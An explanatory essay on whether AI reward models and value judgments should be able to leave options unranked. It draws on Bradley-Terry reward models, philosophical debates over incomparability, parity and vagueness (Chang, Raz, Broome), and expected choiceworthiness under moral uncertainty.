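# Should an AI's value judgments be allowed to return no verdict?

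## What does it mean for a value judgment to return no verdict?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in accordance with an intended set of values. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* divides it into a normative problem, which values to aim at, and a technical problem, how to make systems act on them. Work on both often assumes that values give every possible action or answer a numerical score, with higher scores for better options. Human value judgments have gaps. People sometimes find neither of two options better but would not call them equal, and on some questions they have no settled view. Should the values that developers aim at have the same gaps, and should a model that learns those values be able to leave an input unscored?

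Mathematics has a vocabulary for this. A total function gives an output for every input it can receive. A partial function is undefined on some inputs. Division is partial, because no number answers 5 ÷ 0. So is subtraction if only the counting numbers may serve as answers, because then 3 − 5 has none. Computers still have to do something at such points, and the common standard for computer arithmetic reserves a special value, "not a number", for results like the square root of −1. An evaluator of options can work the same way and return no verdict, which means that it ranks no option above another and does not call them equal either. (Strictly, a function that returns a label of this kind is total again, over a larger set of outputs. Little hangs on that, provided that whatever reads the label does not treat it as a score.)

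### How a reward model comes to score everything

Many of the scores that shape language models come from a reward model, which developers train on human comparisons and then use to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how a reward model produces its scores. Developers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that outputs a single number. For a prompt x and a response y, the network computes a list of features, φ(x, y), which has 4,096 entries in a model such as Mistral 7B. In the simplest version, the head multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. A weighted sum exists for any list of numbers, so the architecture gives a score to every text that fits into the network, without developers having to decide that every response has a value.

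The learned weights come from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the pick to the two scores r₁ and r₂:

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to fit these probabilities to the raters' picks as closely as possible. The formula uses only the gap r₁ − r₂, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities, and pairwise data cannot determine where zero lies.

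In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or piece of text that a language model handles as one unit.) The vocabularies had about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3, and even fragments of computer code and variations of whitespace received scores. One small model scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "pathologist" at −9.25, close to "massacres" at −9.31.

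The closest such a model can come to returning no verdict is a 50/50 prediction, which means that the two scores are equal and each response should win half of the comparisons between them. Raters produce this pattern when they find the responses equally good and pick at random, when half firmly prefer one and half firmly prefer the other, or when nobody can compare the two but everyone has to choose. A single number cannot distinguish these cases. Fitting the model better does not help when the population is divided. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that no finite set of pairwise choices identifies how preferences are spread among different kinds of raters. Identifying that spread takes rankings of three or more responses.

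A 50/50 prediction also implies more than a blank does. If A and B have equal scores, and B and C do, then A and C must have equal scores too, and any increase in A's score puts it ahead of both. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains this rigidity by counting parameters. Ten items form 45 pairs, so a full table of preferences would need 45 probabilities. Bradley-Terry has only nine free parameters, and whatever their values, they put all ten items into one consistent ordering. Where such an ordering exists, having fewer parameters helps because the model can be estimated from fewer comparisons, but the model cannot represent a pair that has no order.

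In practice, reward models often fail to give even 50/50 odds when annotators disagree or call a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Bradley-Terry reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on these pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. When most annotators had called a tie, one of the models still gave its higher-scored response an average 66% chance of being preferred, compared with 79% when annotators agreed on a preference.

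Raters have sometimes been able to report that they have no verdict. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and could mark one as better, mark both as equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them. The team recorded "equally good" as a label split evenly between the two clips and left the incomparable pairs out of the database, so the reward model was never trained on them. Some later designs don't allow even a tie. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning before it judges two responses and must choose one as better.

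### Two policies and a range of weights

Suppose an AI system has to compare two policies on liberty and welfare. Policy A scores 8 on liberty and 3 on welfare, while Policy B scores 4 on liberty and 6 on welfare. If liberty has weight w and welfare has weight 1 − w, then A is worth 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and B is worth 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w. The two are equal when w = 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Weight on liberty | Worth of A | Worth of B | Ahead |
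|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5.4 | B |
| 3/7 | 5.14 | 5.14 | level |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | A |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.8 | A |

An evaluator that uses a single weight always reaches an answer, though at exactly 3/7 the answer is a tie. Suppose instead that several weights are permissible, meaning that the values in question rule none of them out. If the permissible weights run from 0.5 to 0.6, A wins at all of them, so the verdict is A. If they run from 0.3 to 0.6, B wins at the weights below 3/7 and A wins at those above it, so there is no verdict.

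*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) states the general rule that x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every utility function u in a set U. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and in the example each permissible weight supplies one such function. So x is better than y when every function in U scores x at least as high as y and at least one scores it higher. The two are equal when every function scores them the same. When one function scores x higher and another scores y higher, the rule gives no verdict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a human expert label a pair with any of the four possible results, which are better, worse, equal and no verdict.

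When the set contains only one function, the rule reduces to ordinary scoring, so complete scoring is a special case of it. With many functions, an evaluator that cannot rank A against B can still reject a third policy that scores 2 on both values, because that policy is worth 2 at every weight.

A and B each have a score at every weight, but their order is undefined. In other cases, an option has no score at all. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) works with utility functions that are defined on only some of the options. Someone who asks for "partial values" may want either a reward model that gives some inputs no score or one that scores two inputs but leaves them unranked.

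No single score can reproduce a ranking that leaves a pair unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or ordered. For example, the middle weight, 0.45, preserves every verdict on which all weights from 0.3 to 0.6 agree. But it also gives A a score of 5.25 and B a score of 5.10, which ranks A above B even though not all weights in the range do. A defender of complete scoring can accept this and reply that somebody has to pick in the end, and that the middle weight is as fair a choice as any.

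### Why a verdict may be missing

The rule does not specify why the set contains more than one function, but the reason determines what, if anything, would supply the missing verdict.

Sometimes the evaluator lacks a fact. For example, if the weight is fixed at 0.5 but B's welfare score could be anything from 6 to 8, then B is worth between 5 and 6, while A is worth 5.5. The comparison has an answer, and a study of B's effects would reveal it.

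Two options are incomparable if, even when all the relevant facts are known, neither is better and they are not equally good. Some authors call this incommensurability. Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, assumes a judge who is acquainted with both options. On this account, x is better than y if reason requires preferring x, meaning that every preference ordering reason permits ranks x above y. This is similar to the rule above. If weights of 0.3 and 0.6 are both permissible for someone who knows everything relevant, no study will settle whether A or B is better. Philosophers dispute whether any real pair of options is incomparable in this sense.

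Vagueness can look like incommensurability to an observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes the two by truth value. If A and B are incommensurable, the claims that A is better, that B is better and that they are equal are all false. If the comparison is vague, each of these claims is neither true nor false, as with "he is bald" said of a man with thinning hair. Suppose that liberty has one correct weight, but that "the correct weight" is a vague phrase that could refer to any value from 0.3 to 0.6. Any precise value in that range makes A better, B better or the two exactly equal, but it is indeterminate which of these results holds.

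A group can also lack a verdict even though each member has one. If one resident weights liberty at 0.3 and another at 0.6, each has a complete ranking, but they have no complete ranking in common. The formal rule covers this case as well as that of a single undecided person, since *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) allows the set to represent either one decision maker unsure of future tastes or several agents. Reward-model training does not leave such cases open. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) found that standard preference learning combines the preferences of divided raters by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it would beat the alternatives. In its leading example, low-income students cared a great deal about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid, but their preferences got too little weight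 because they were a minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every training objective of this type contains a collective decision rule, whether or not anyone chose it.

Last, the values may not apply to the question at all, in which case neither more information nor a vote would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of comparing the number four with the colour blue for tastiness. Considering a run of whitespace as a candidate for the greatest thing ever seems to be another example.

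Datasets seldom record which of these reasons applied. Drago and colleagues distinguish pairs left unranked because the data was incomplete or the request was ambiguous from pairs left unranked because of a real conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in driving. They note that practitioners discard both kinds to avoid having to tell them apart.

### Ties, zeros and refusals

A tie is a verdict that two options are equally good, which is different from returning no verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores the correct answers close together and above any wrong answer. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie but may not settle a comparison that has no verdict. If A's welfare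 score rises from 3 to 3.1, the tie at w = 3/7 breaks in A's favour. But if all weights from 0.3 to 0.6 are permissible, the same improvement still leaves no verdict, because at w = 0.3 B is still ahead, by 5.4 to 4.57. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow ties, but *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that these extensions treat a tie as near-equality. In its own data on which of two items shows a given feature more, the most common outcome is that neither item is mentioned, which can mean that the feature was not salient.

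Software that fills a blank with zero has ranked the option, because zero is higher than −1 and lower than 1. In a Bradley-Terry model, zero's position is also arbitrary. In the small model where "LOVE" scored 4.56 and the worst tokens scored below −9.5, a zero would have put the blank well above the midpoint of the scale.

A refusal can rest on a definite verdict. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* gives the example of a chatbot asked for bomb-making instructions. Declining is better than complying, so the evaluator has ranked the options. Raters compare refusals with other responses, and with each other, as they would any text. In one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the disagreements they sampled involved two refusals worded differently. Conversely, a system with no verdict on policies A and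 B can still describe both and explain at which weights each one is better.

### Where a blank can sit

The values that developers aim at may have a gap, because no correct ranking of A and B exists or because the people concerned have never agreed on one. The learned model of those values may also have a gap, because the training data did not cover the input. Finally, the system may abstain, which means that it declines to answer or to score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, whose labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions and the raters' expertise. The proxy's gaps need not match those in the values it approximates, and it may rank A and B even when no correct ranking exists.

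An argument for a blank in one place therefore does not settle the others. If A and B are incomparable, that is a reason to leave them unranked in the target. A developer might still prefer a learned model that scores every input, since an optimiser needs a score to increase, and handle the gap elsewhere. Even if every moral question had a correct answer, there would still be good reason for a model with little data to abstain on some of them. A blank in the output may come from an operator's rule against political advice, even when the values are complete and the model is confident. Action is the hardest place for a blank, because doing nothing also has consequences. If a self-driving car cannot rank two lanes and does nothing, it stays in the lane it is already in.

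## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

Arguments that there are gaps in values themselves, rather than in a model that learns them, usually start from a hard choice. Philosophers still use one that Sartre (1946) described. A student had lost his brother in the German offensive of 1940, and his mother now lived only for him. He could go to England to join the Free French Forces, or stay and help her to live. Staying was sure to help one person, while going might serve a whole nation or achieve nothing if he got stuck in a camp in Spain or ended up filling in forms. Sartre could find no principle that settled the matter, and his only advice was "You are free, therefore choose". Even if the student refused to treat anyone merely as a means, for example, he would still risk using either his mother or the people who were fighting on his behalf.

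Suppose the student concludes that neither option is better. According to a well-known argument, it doesn't follow that they are equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, imagines that the student could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought, and that he still has no preference. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives the argument a general form. Applied to the student, it runs:

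1. Going is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Going and contributing slightly more is better than just going.
3. Going and contributing slightly more is still not better than staying.
4. So going and staying are not equally good, and none of the three relations holds between them.

The last step relies on the rule that if two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is also heavier than the other.

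The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version of the argument about preferences to the 1950s. The philosopher Joseph Raz later used the argument to compare a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and called the possibility of a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability". Rabinowicz (2009) notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that Raz did not expect every incommensurable pair to have this mark. Two options could lack any ranking even though every improvement to one would make it better than the other.

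The two policies from the previous section show the same pattern. Policy A scored 8 on liberty and 3 on welfare, Policy B scored 4 and 6, and the permissible weights on liberty ran from 0.3 to 0.6. Raising A's liberty score to 8.5 gives a new policy, A+, which is better than A at every permissible weight. With a weight of w on liberty, A+ is worth 8.5w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5.5w and B is still worth 6 − 2w, so the crossing point moves from 3/7 to 0.4, which is still inside the permissible range. B wins at 0.3, by 5.4 to 4.65, and A+ wins at 0.6, by 6.3 to 4.8. If A and B were equal, A+ would beat B at every permissible weight, so they are not equal.

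A large enough improvement settles the comparison. If A's liberty score were above 11, A would beat B at every permissible weight, and if it were below 6, A would lose at every one. Between those scores, the two options are unranked. The arithmetic shows that this pattern is consistent, but it assumes a range of permissible weights, and philosophers disagree about what such a range represents and whether real values have one.

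### What a correct evaluator would report

Raz holds that neither option is better, that they are not equal, and that they do not compare in any other way, so a correct evaluator would output "incomparable". He also thought that some goods depend on incomparability. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, someone offers a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and the person is indignant. Raz thought that people capable of companionship believe it cannot be compared with money. He did not conclude that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason.

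Chang accepts that none of the three relations holds but denies that the options are therefore incomparable. Someone who knew only "better" and "worse" would wrongly call equal options incomparable, and people who recognize only three relations may be making the same mistake. Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Imagine a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each a little worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a very bad one, Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, and therefore comparable with him. Chang then holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Applying this principle at each step back up the chain implies that Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo. If neither is more creative and they are not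 equally creative, a correct evaluator would output "on a par".

Chang concedes that the principle about small changes has exceptions. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. Then outcomes that give two people well-being levels of (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable, but raising (9, 10) to (10, 10) makes it better than (10, 9). Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where the relevant considerations can be traded off against each other. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument resembles the ancient paradox that a single grain is a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. If "comparable" is vague, the chain most plausibly fails for the same reason as the paradox. If it is precise, Elson argues, Chang either assumes what she needs to prove or relies on a principle that will not persuade anyone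 who doubts it. The example of the two policies doesn't settle whether Raz or Chang is right, since its numbers fit both "incomparable" and "on a par".

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, explains the same cases by the vagueness of words like "better". Broome thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive, because it is indeterminate how size, setting and technical achievement weigh against one another. A vague word has several acceptable "sharpenings", or ways of making it precise. On supervaluationism, the theory of vagueness Broome draws on, a statement is true if and only if it is true on all of them. If each weight from 0.3 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better", it is true that A is better than, worse than or equal to B, but none of the statements "A is better", "A is worse" and "A and B are equal" is true, so the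 correct output is "indeterminate".

If Broome is right, the small-improvement argument fails. A and B are equal at a weight of 3/7, which is one of the acceptable weights, so the claim that they are equal is not false. Rabinowicz explains that it can be indeterminate whether two options are equal, and indeterminate whether an improved version of one is better than the other, even though the improved version is determinately better than the original.

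Epistemicists hold that there is a fact about how the options rank, but that people do not know it. Suppose the correct weight on liberty is 0.45. Then A was better than B from the start, by 5.25 to 5.10, and a judge who cannot find out the weight will be unable to rank them both before and after the improvement. An evaluator that also lacks the weight should output "unknown", though it would rank A first if it had the weight.

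*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) interprets the weights as permissions. Each admissible weighting gives an ordering of the options that a person may reasonably adopt. As in Rabinowicz's earlier account, A is better than B only if every such ordering ranks A higher. When the orderings disagree, the output is "either preference is permitted".

They also measure how far the orderings disagree. Across the 31 weights from 0.30 to 0.60 in steps of 0.01, A is ahead of B at 18 and A+ is ahead of B at 20. A version of A with a liberty score of 10.8 is ahead at 30, which makes it "almost better" than B. The measure fits how some hard comparisons feel easier than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was more of a genius, somewhat easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, and easy to favour Einstein over Salieri.

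However, "almost better" can form a cycle. If three permissible orderings rank x, y and z as xyz, yzx and zxy, then x ranks above y in two of the three, y above z in two, and z above x in two. With more options rotated in the same way, the share can get as close to 100% as one likes. A developer who treated "almost better" as "better" could therefore end up with a cycle that no set of scores can represent. Hájek and Rabinowicz use this feature to resist Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the proposal a step forward but argue that it avoids the conclusion only by accepting serious drawbacks.

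| Account | Output for A and B | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | "incomparable" | any positive relation between the two |
| Vagueness | "indeterminate" | a determinate answer about which relation holds |
| Hidden fact | "unknown" | the evaluator's knowledge of the ranking |
| Parity | "on a par" | nothing |
| Several permissible orderings | "either preference is permitted" | nothing |

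The single "no verdict" label that Drago and colleagues offer their expert would cover all five outputs, because each leaves A and B unranked without calling them equal. Three of them mean that an answer is missing, for different reasons: with "incomparable", the values don't rank the pair; with "indeterminate", the meaning of "better" doesn't settle the ranking; and with "unknown", the values rank every pair but the evaluator doesn't know how. The other two, "on a par" and "either preference is permitted", are answers. If Chang is right, a rule that labelled every pair as better, worse, equal or on a par could be a total function.

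Such a rule could not work by giving each option a score, because B is on a par with both A and A+, even though A+ is better than A. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, conclude that a machine would have to learn parity from pairs of items, each labelled with one of four possible relations, and that such datasets would be hugely complex.

Whether a coin flip is permissible may also depend on which label applies. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes building machines that can recognise hard choices. She argues that a coin flip is never permissible under parity, but always permissible under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy if we consider only how the options relate to each other. Ordinary reactions don't follow this division so closely. Wang finds a coin toss unfitting for Sartre's student but appropriate for choosing between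 holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, although both choices have the same structure. Discomfort with the coin may depend more on how much is at stake than on which label applies.

### Could the judge simply be unsure?

The small-improvement argument works only if the judge knows that neither going nor the improved version of going is better than staying. The options in these cases are very different, which makes them hard to judge, so perhaps the student can say only that he doesn't know.

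Chang answers with a case that is hard to explain by ignorance. Someone tastes a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup but still no better than the coffee. The taster is the authority on what tastes better to them, so there seems to be no fact they are missing. An epistemicist can accept this and reply that nobody has the same authority on which career or moral choice is better.

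Chang's next example is therefore about merit. An appointments committee reads everything that two philosophers, Aye and Bea, have written, gathers opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members think they have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than too little evidence to tell. An epistemicist, who must treat this as a mistake, has to explain why careful people make it so often. That demand is fair, but it does not establish that Aye is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Bea. We would expect the committee to have the same evidence if the two were very close. The argument also needs the judgment that a slightly better Aye would still not be better than Bea, which is harder to check.

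Another version of the argument avoids judgments about particular cases. Chang assumes that, for some pairs of very different careers, one extra dollar of salary cannot turn the worse career into the better one. Start with a version of the first career that is worse than the second and add dollars until it is better. Some version along the way must be neither better nor worse. If that version were equal to the second career, adding fifty cents would make it better and removing fifty cents would make it worse. Those salaries differ by one dollar, which contradicts the assumption.

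Defenders of complete rankings can reject the assumption. If the correct weight on liberty is 0.45, A loses to B when A's liberty score is 7.66 and wins when it is 7.67. Such an exact threshold sounds absurd, but the alternatives have exact thresholds too. If the weights range from 0.3 to 0.6, the unranked band begins at exactly 6 and ends at exactly 11. Broome's account has a sharp line between versions of A for which "A is better" is true and versions for which it is not true. Broome finds that line hard to believe in but accepts it as the lesser of two evils.

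Some defenders argue from logic and language instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view, which it links to Donald Regan and to Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, that natural language or the concepts involved leave no room for incommensurability. One argument for this view treats it as a law of logic that, of any two things, one has at least as much of a given quality as the other. If so, premises 1 to 3 cannot all be true, however the student feels. Broome's account preserves something close to this law, because on his account "better, worse or equal" is true of every pair. The two views still disagree about whether anything determines which of the three it is. According to Wang, most philosophers who work on the subject think the student's choice would stay hard even with perfect foresight about the war and his mother. Wang calls epistemicism a minority position but does not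 argue against it.

### Broome's collapsing argument

Broome uses "hard indeterminacy" for cases where it is simply false that either option is better and also false that they are equal. Raz's incomparability is of this kind. Broome argues that hard indeterminacy cannot coexist with vagueness, and that since "better" is obviously vague, all of its indeterminacy must be vagueness.

The argument depends on what Broome calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Broome supports it with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb is named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is greater. The suburb should clearly be named after Exe, and Broome thinks this could not be so clear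 unless Exe were greater.

It is false that B is better than the versions of A near the top of the unranked band, with liberty scores just below 11. If the edge of the band were vague, then for some of these versions it would be neither true nor false that they are better than B. But the collapsing principle implies that any such version is better than B, which is a contradiction. A band of hard indeterminacy must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, which Broome finds implausible.

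The collapsing principle is open to doubt, as the example of the two policies shows. Suppose that Raz is right about incomparability, that the lowest permissible weight is vague and could be 0.30 or 0.32, and that A has a liberty score of 10.8. If the range starts at 0.32, A scores higher than B throughout. If it starts at 0.30, B scores higher at the bottom of the range, by 5.40 to 5.34, while A scores higher from 0.32 up, so the two are incomparable. A is better on one reading and B is better on neither, which is a good reason to give A the prize. But it does not follow that A is better on the reading where the two are incomparable. Broome would deny that such readings exist, but his denial rests partly on the collapsing principle itself.

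Other philosophers have also rejected the principle. Carlson calls it dubious in *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004), and Rabinowicz constructs a model in which vagueness and incommensurability coexist. In his later chapter *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome offers two general arguments for the vagueness view, describes neither as conclusive, and adds a third based on how betterness bears on choice. The collapsing argument therefore does not rule out incomparability, although the vagueness view does not depend on that argument.

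### Is choosing a weight like defining a word?

Chang has a different objection to the vagueness view. In her example, Herbert is a borderline case of "bald", and Jack and Jill must each sort him into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile, with nothing else depending on it. If they choose different piles, they have no real disagreement, and either could have flipped a coin. But if they must sort Mozart by whether he was more creative than Michelangelo, and they choose differently, they disagree and each can give arguments. The same goes for whether keeping a promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. Chang concludes that these comparisons are not borderline cases of a vague word, since a stipulation would settle a borderline case.

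A supporter of Broome can point out that the weights from 0.3 to 0.6 look just like the different hair counts at which "bald" might begin. Chang replies that people argue about weights as well. Whether originality matters more than clarity in philosophy is a substantive question that nobody can answer by announcing a definition. Chang does allow for some vagueness in evaluative words. For example, Jack and Jill might settle by agreement whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity. But anyone who thinks that the weights are vague and that people can reasonably argue about them needs to explain how this vagueness differs from that of "bald".

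The answer affects what it means for a developer to set the weight on liberty at 0.45. If the weight is like the boundary of "bald", the developer has made a vague word precise, and a different choice would have been just as correct. If Chang is right, the developer has taken a position on how much liberty matters, and people who would have chosen 0.35 really disagree with the developer about that.

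## What happens when one moral theory is silent or credences are imprecise?

Philosophers have not settled most disputes in ethics, including whether options can be incomparable. People who have to act anyway face moral uncertainty, which means they do not know which moral theory is correct even when they know all the facts. A popular proposal is to treat this like uncertainty about facts and weight each theory's scores by how likely the theory is to be true. This requires every theory to score the options, but a theory that leaves two options unranked does not score them.

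### Averaging over moral theories

An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. A person's credence in a theory is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) gives the expected choiceworthiness of an option A as a sum over theories:

EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + …

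Here P(T₁) is the person's credence in the first theory, and c₁(A) is A's choiceworthiness according to that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest sum. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) call this rule the most popular in the literature, though they defend a rival in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*.

MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) motivates maximizing expected choiceworthiness with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug, one human patient and two chimpanzees with the same illness. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the vial would almost cure the human and half cure the chimpanzees, which is worth 99 on the first view and 199 on the second. Giving it all to the human would be better by 1 on the first view, and giving it all to the chimpanzees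 would be better by 1 on the second, but either choice would risk a serious wrong for that tiny gain. Splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 199 = 149, and neither alternative exceeds 100.

The average makes sense only if a unit of choiceworthiness means the same in both theories. Sometimes the content of the theories provides a common scale. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, imagines Alice, who is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. Both theories she considers value pleasure in the same way, so a unit of pleasure can serve as the common measure. Theories with less in common, such as Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, are much harder to put on one scale.

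### How a 1% credence can erase a verdict

Suppose someone has 99% credence in a theory that puts option x ahead of option y by 10, and 1% credence in a theory on which the two are incomparable. The first theory contributes 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to x's expected lead. The second provides no number to multiply by 0.01, so the total is undefined. It would still be undefined if the credence in the second theory were one in a million. MacAskill calls this the problem of infectious incomparability.

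The damage is smaller if the second theory limits the difference between x and y to a range, like the range of permissible weights on liberty and welfare. If the difference runs from −5 to 5, x's expected lead is 9.9 plus or minus 0.05, and x wins. If it runs from −2,000 to 2,000, the lead is 9.9 plus or minus 20, and there is no verdict. The cut-off is plus or minus 990, since 1% of 990 is 9.9. If credence in the second theory falls from 1% to 0.1%, the cut-off rises to 9,990. A limited range therefore matters less as the credence falls, but an unlimited range prevents a verdict at any credence above zero.

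In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) similarly distinguish mild from radical incomparability. On a mild view, two values can be compared in some cases but not others. Becoming an outstanding clarinettist is better than becoming a mediocre philosopher, but becoming an excellent clarinettist can't be ranked against becoming an excellent philosopher. For such views, they suggest filling in the theory's gaps in every way consistent with its existing rankings. One option is then better than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness on every such "coherent completion". Some pairs will remain unranked, which they think is acceptable.

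On a radical view, two values never trade off. In one example, someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. The options are to save a hundred lives, to prevent a different person's headache, or to do nothing. Utilitarianism scores these at 1,000,000, 1 and 0. One completion of the radical view scores preventing the headache at a trillion and saving the lives at 1. Averaging that completion with utilitarianism gives about 100 million for the headache and about 999,900 for the lives. Saving the lives scores higher under other completions, so the method returns no verdict on an easy choice.

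MacAskill points out that the problem arises even if there is only a slight chance that an option would produce more of one value and less of another, and almost every real option carries such a chance. He calls this "pretty terrifying". Tarsney replies that the problem is not special to moral uncertainty. An investor who is sure that patriotism and family are incomparable, and who thinks there is a tiny chance that buying shares would affect both, faces the same problem, yet nobody concludes that investors should stop calculating expected returns. This is a good reason not to blame the averaging of moral theories in particular, but decision theorists still have to explain why the investor may carry on.

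### Nihilism

Moral nihilism, on which nothing is good or bad, right or wrong, is the most extreme case of silence. Unlike a view on which all options are equally good, it assigns them no numbers. The equal-goodness view assigns every option the same number, so a 1% credence in it would leave x's lead at 9.9. MacAskill notes that many intelligent philosophers defend nihilism and that it is hard to see how it could be logically false, so a credence of zero looks unreasonable. But any credence above zero makes every option's expected choiceworthiness undefined.

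Jacob Ross argued in 2006 that we can ignore nihilism when deciding what to do. Suppose Ross has 99% credence in nihilism and 1% in a theory on which it is better to send a runaway trolley left than right. The second theory gives him some reason to send it left, and nihilism gives him no reason to send it right, so left is the rational choice. MacAskill reconstructs the underlying principle as saying that if some theories in which you have credence rank x above y, and none ranks y above x, you should choose x.

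This principle can produce cyclic rankings when theories have partial gaps. MacAskill imagines a world leader who must choose among three policies and divides their credence among three theories. The first theory ranks A above B, the second ranks B above C, and the third ranks C above A. On each theory, the remaining policy is incomparable with the other two. The principle then ranks A over B, B over C and C over A. MacAskill thinks the principle seems right only because it resembles a sounder one, which applies when all the other theories rank the two options as equal. Nihilism doesn't rank any options as equal, so the sounder principle doesn't justify ignoring it.

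Tarsney repairs the argument with Broome's definition of equality. Two things are equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other. If nothing is better than anything else, every pair meets these conditions trivially, so nihilism counts as a tie and can be set aside under the sounder principle after all. The world leader's theories do not count as ties. On the first theory, for example, A is better than B but C is not better than B, so A and C are not equal and the circle does not arise.

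Tarsney is more worried that nihilism undermines the principle used against it. One version of nihilism holds that only fundamental physical things exist and that these don't include reasons or values, so no claim about what anyone should do is true. "You should choose x" is such a claim, so anyone with more than 50% credence in this version must think the principle more likely false than true. Tarsney answers that the principle would have to apply to people whether or not they believe it. A convinced nihilist would not accept that, although on their view nothing is wrong with acting as if nihilism were false.

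### Two repairs for theories with partial gaps

Answering nihilism would not resolve what MacAskill regards as the larger problem, which is that some theories rank some pairs of options but not others. Picking a single completion of each theory would let an arbitrary initial choice determine everything that follows. The completion method averages the theories first and then asks what to do about any gap in the result. MacAskill instead asks what it would be rational to choose under each theory, given its gaps, and then combines the answers. If a theory cannot compare x and y, it counts both as permissible. In the opening example, 99% of the person's credence then favours x and the other 1% permits either, so his method selects x.

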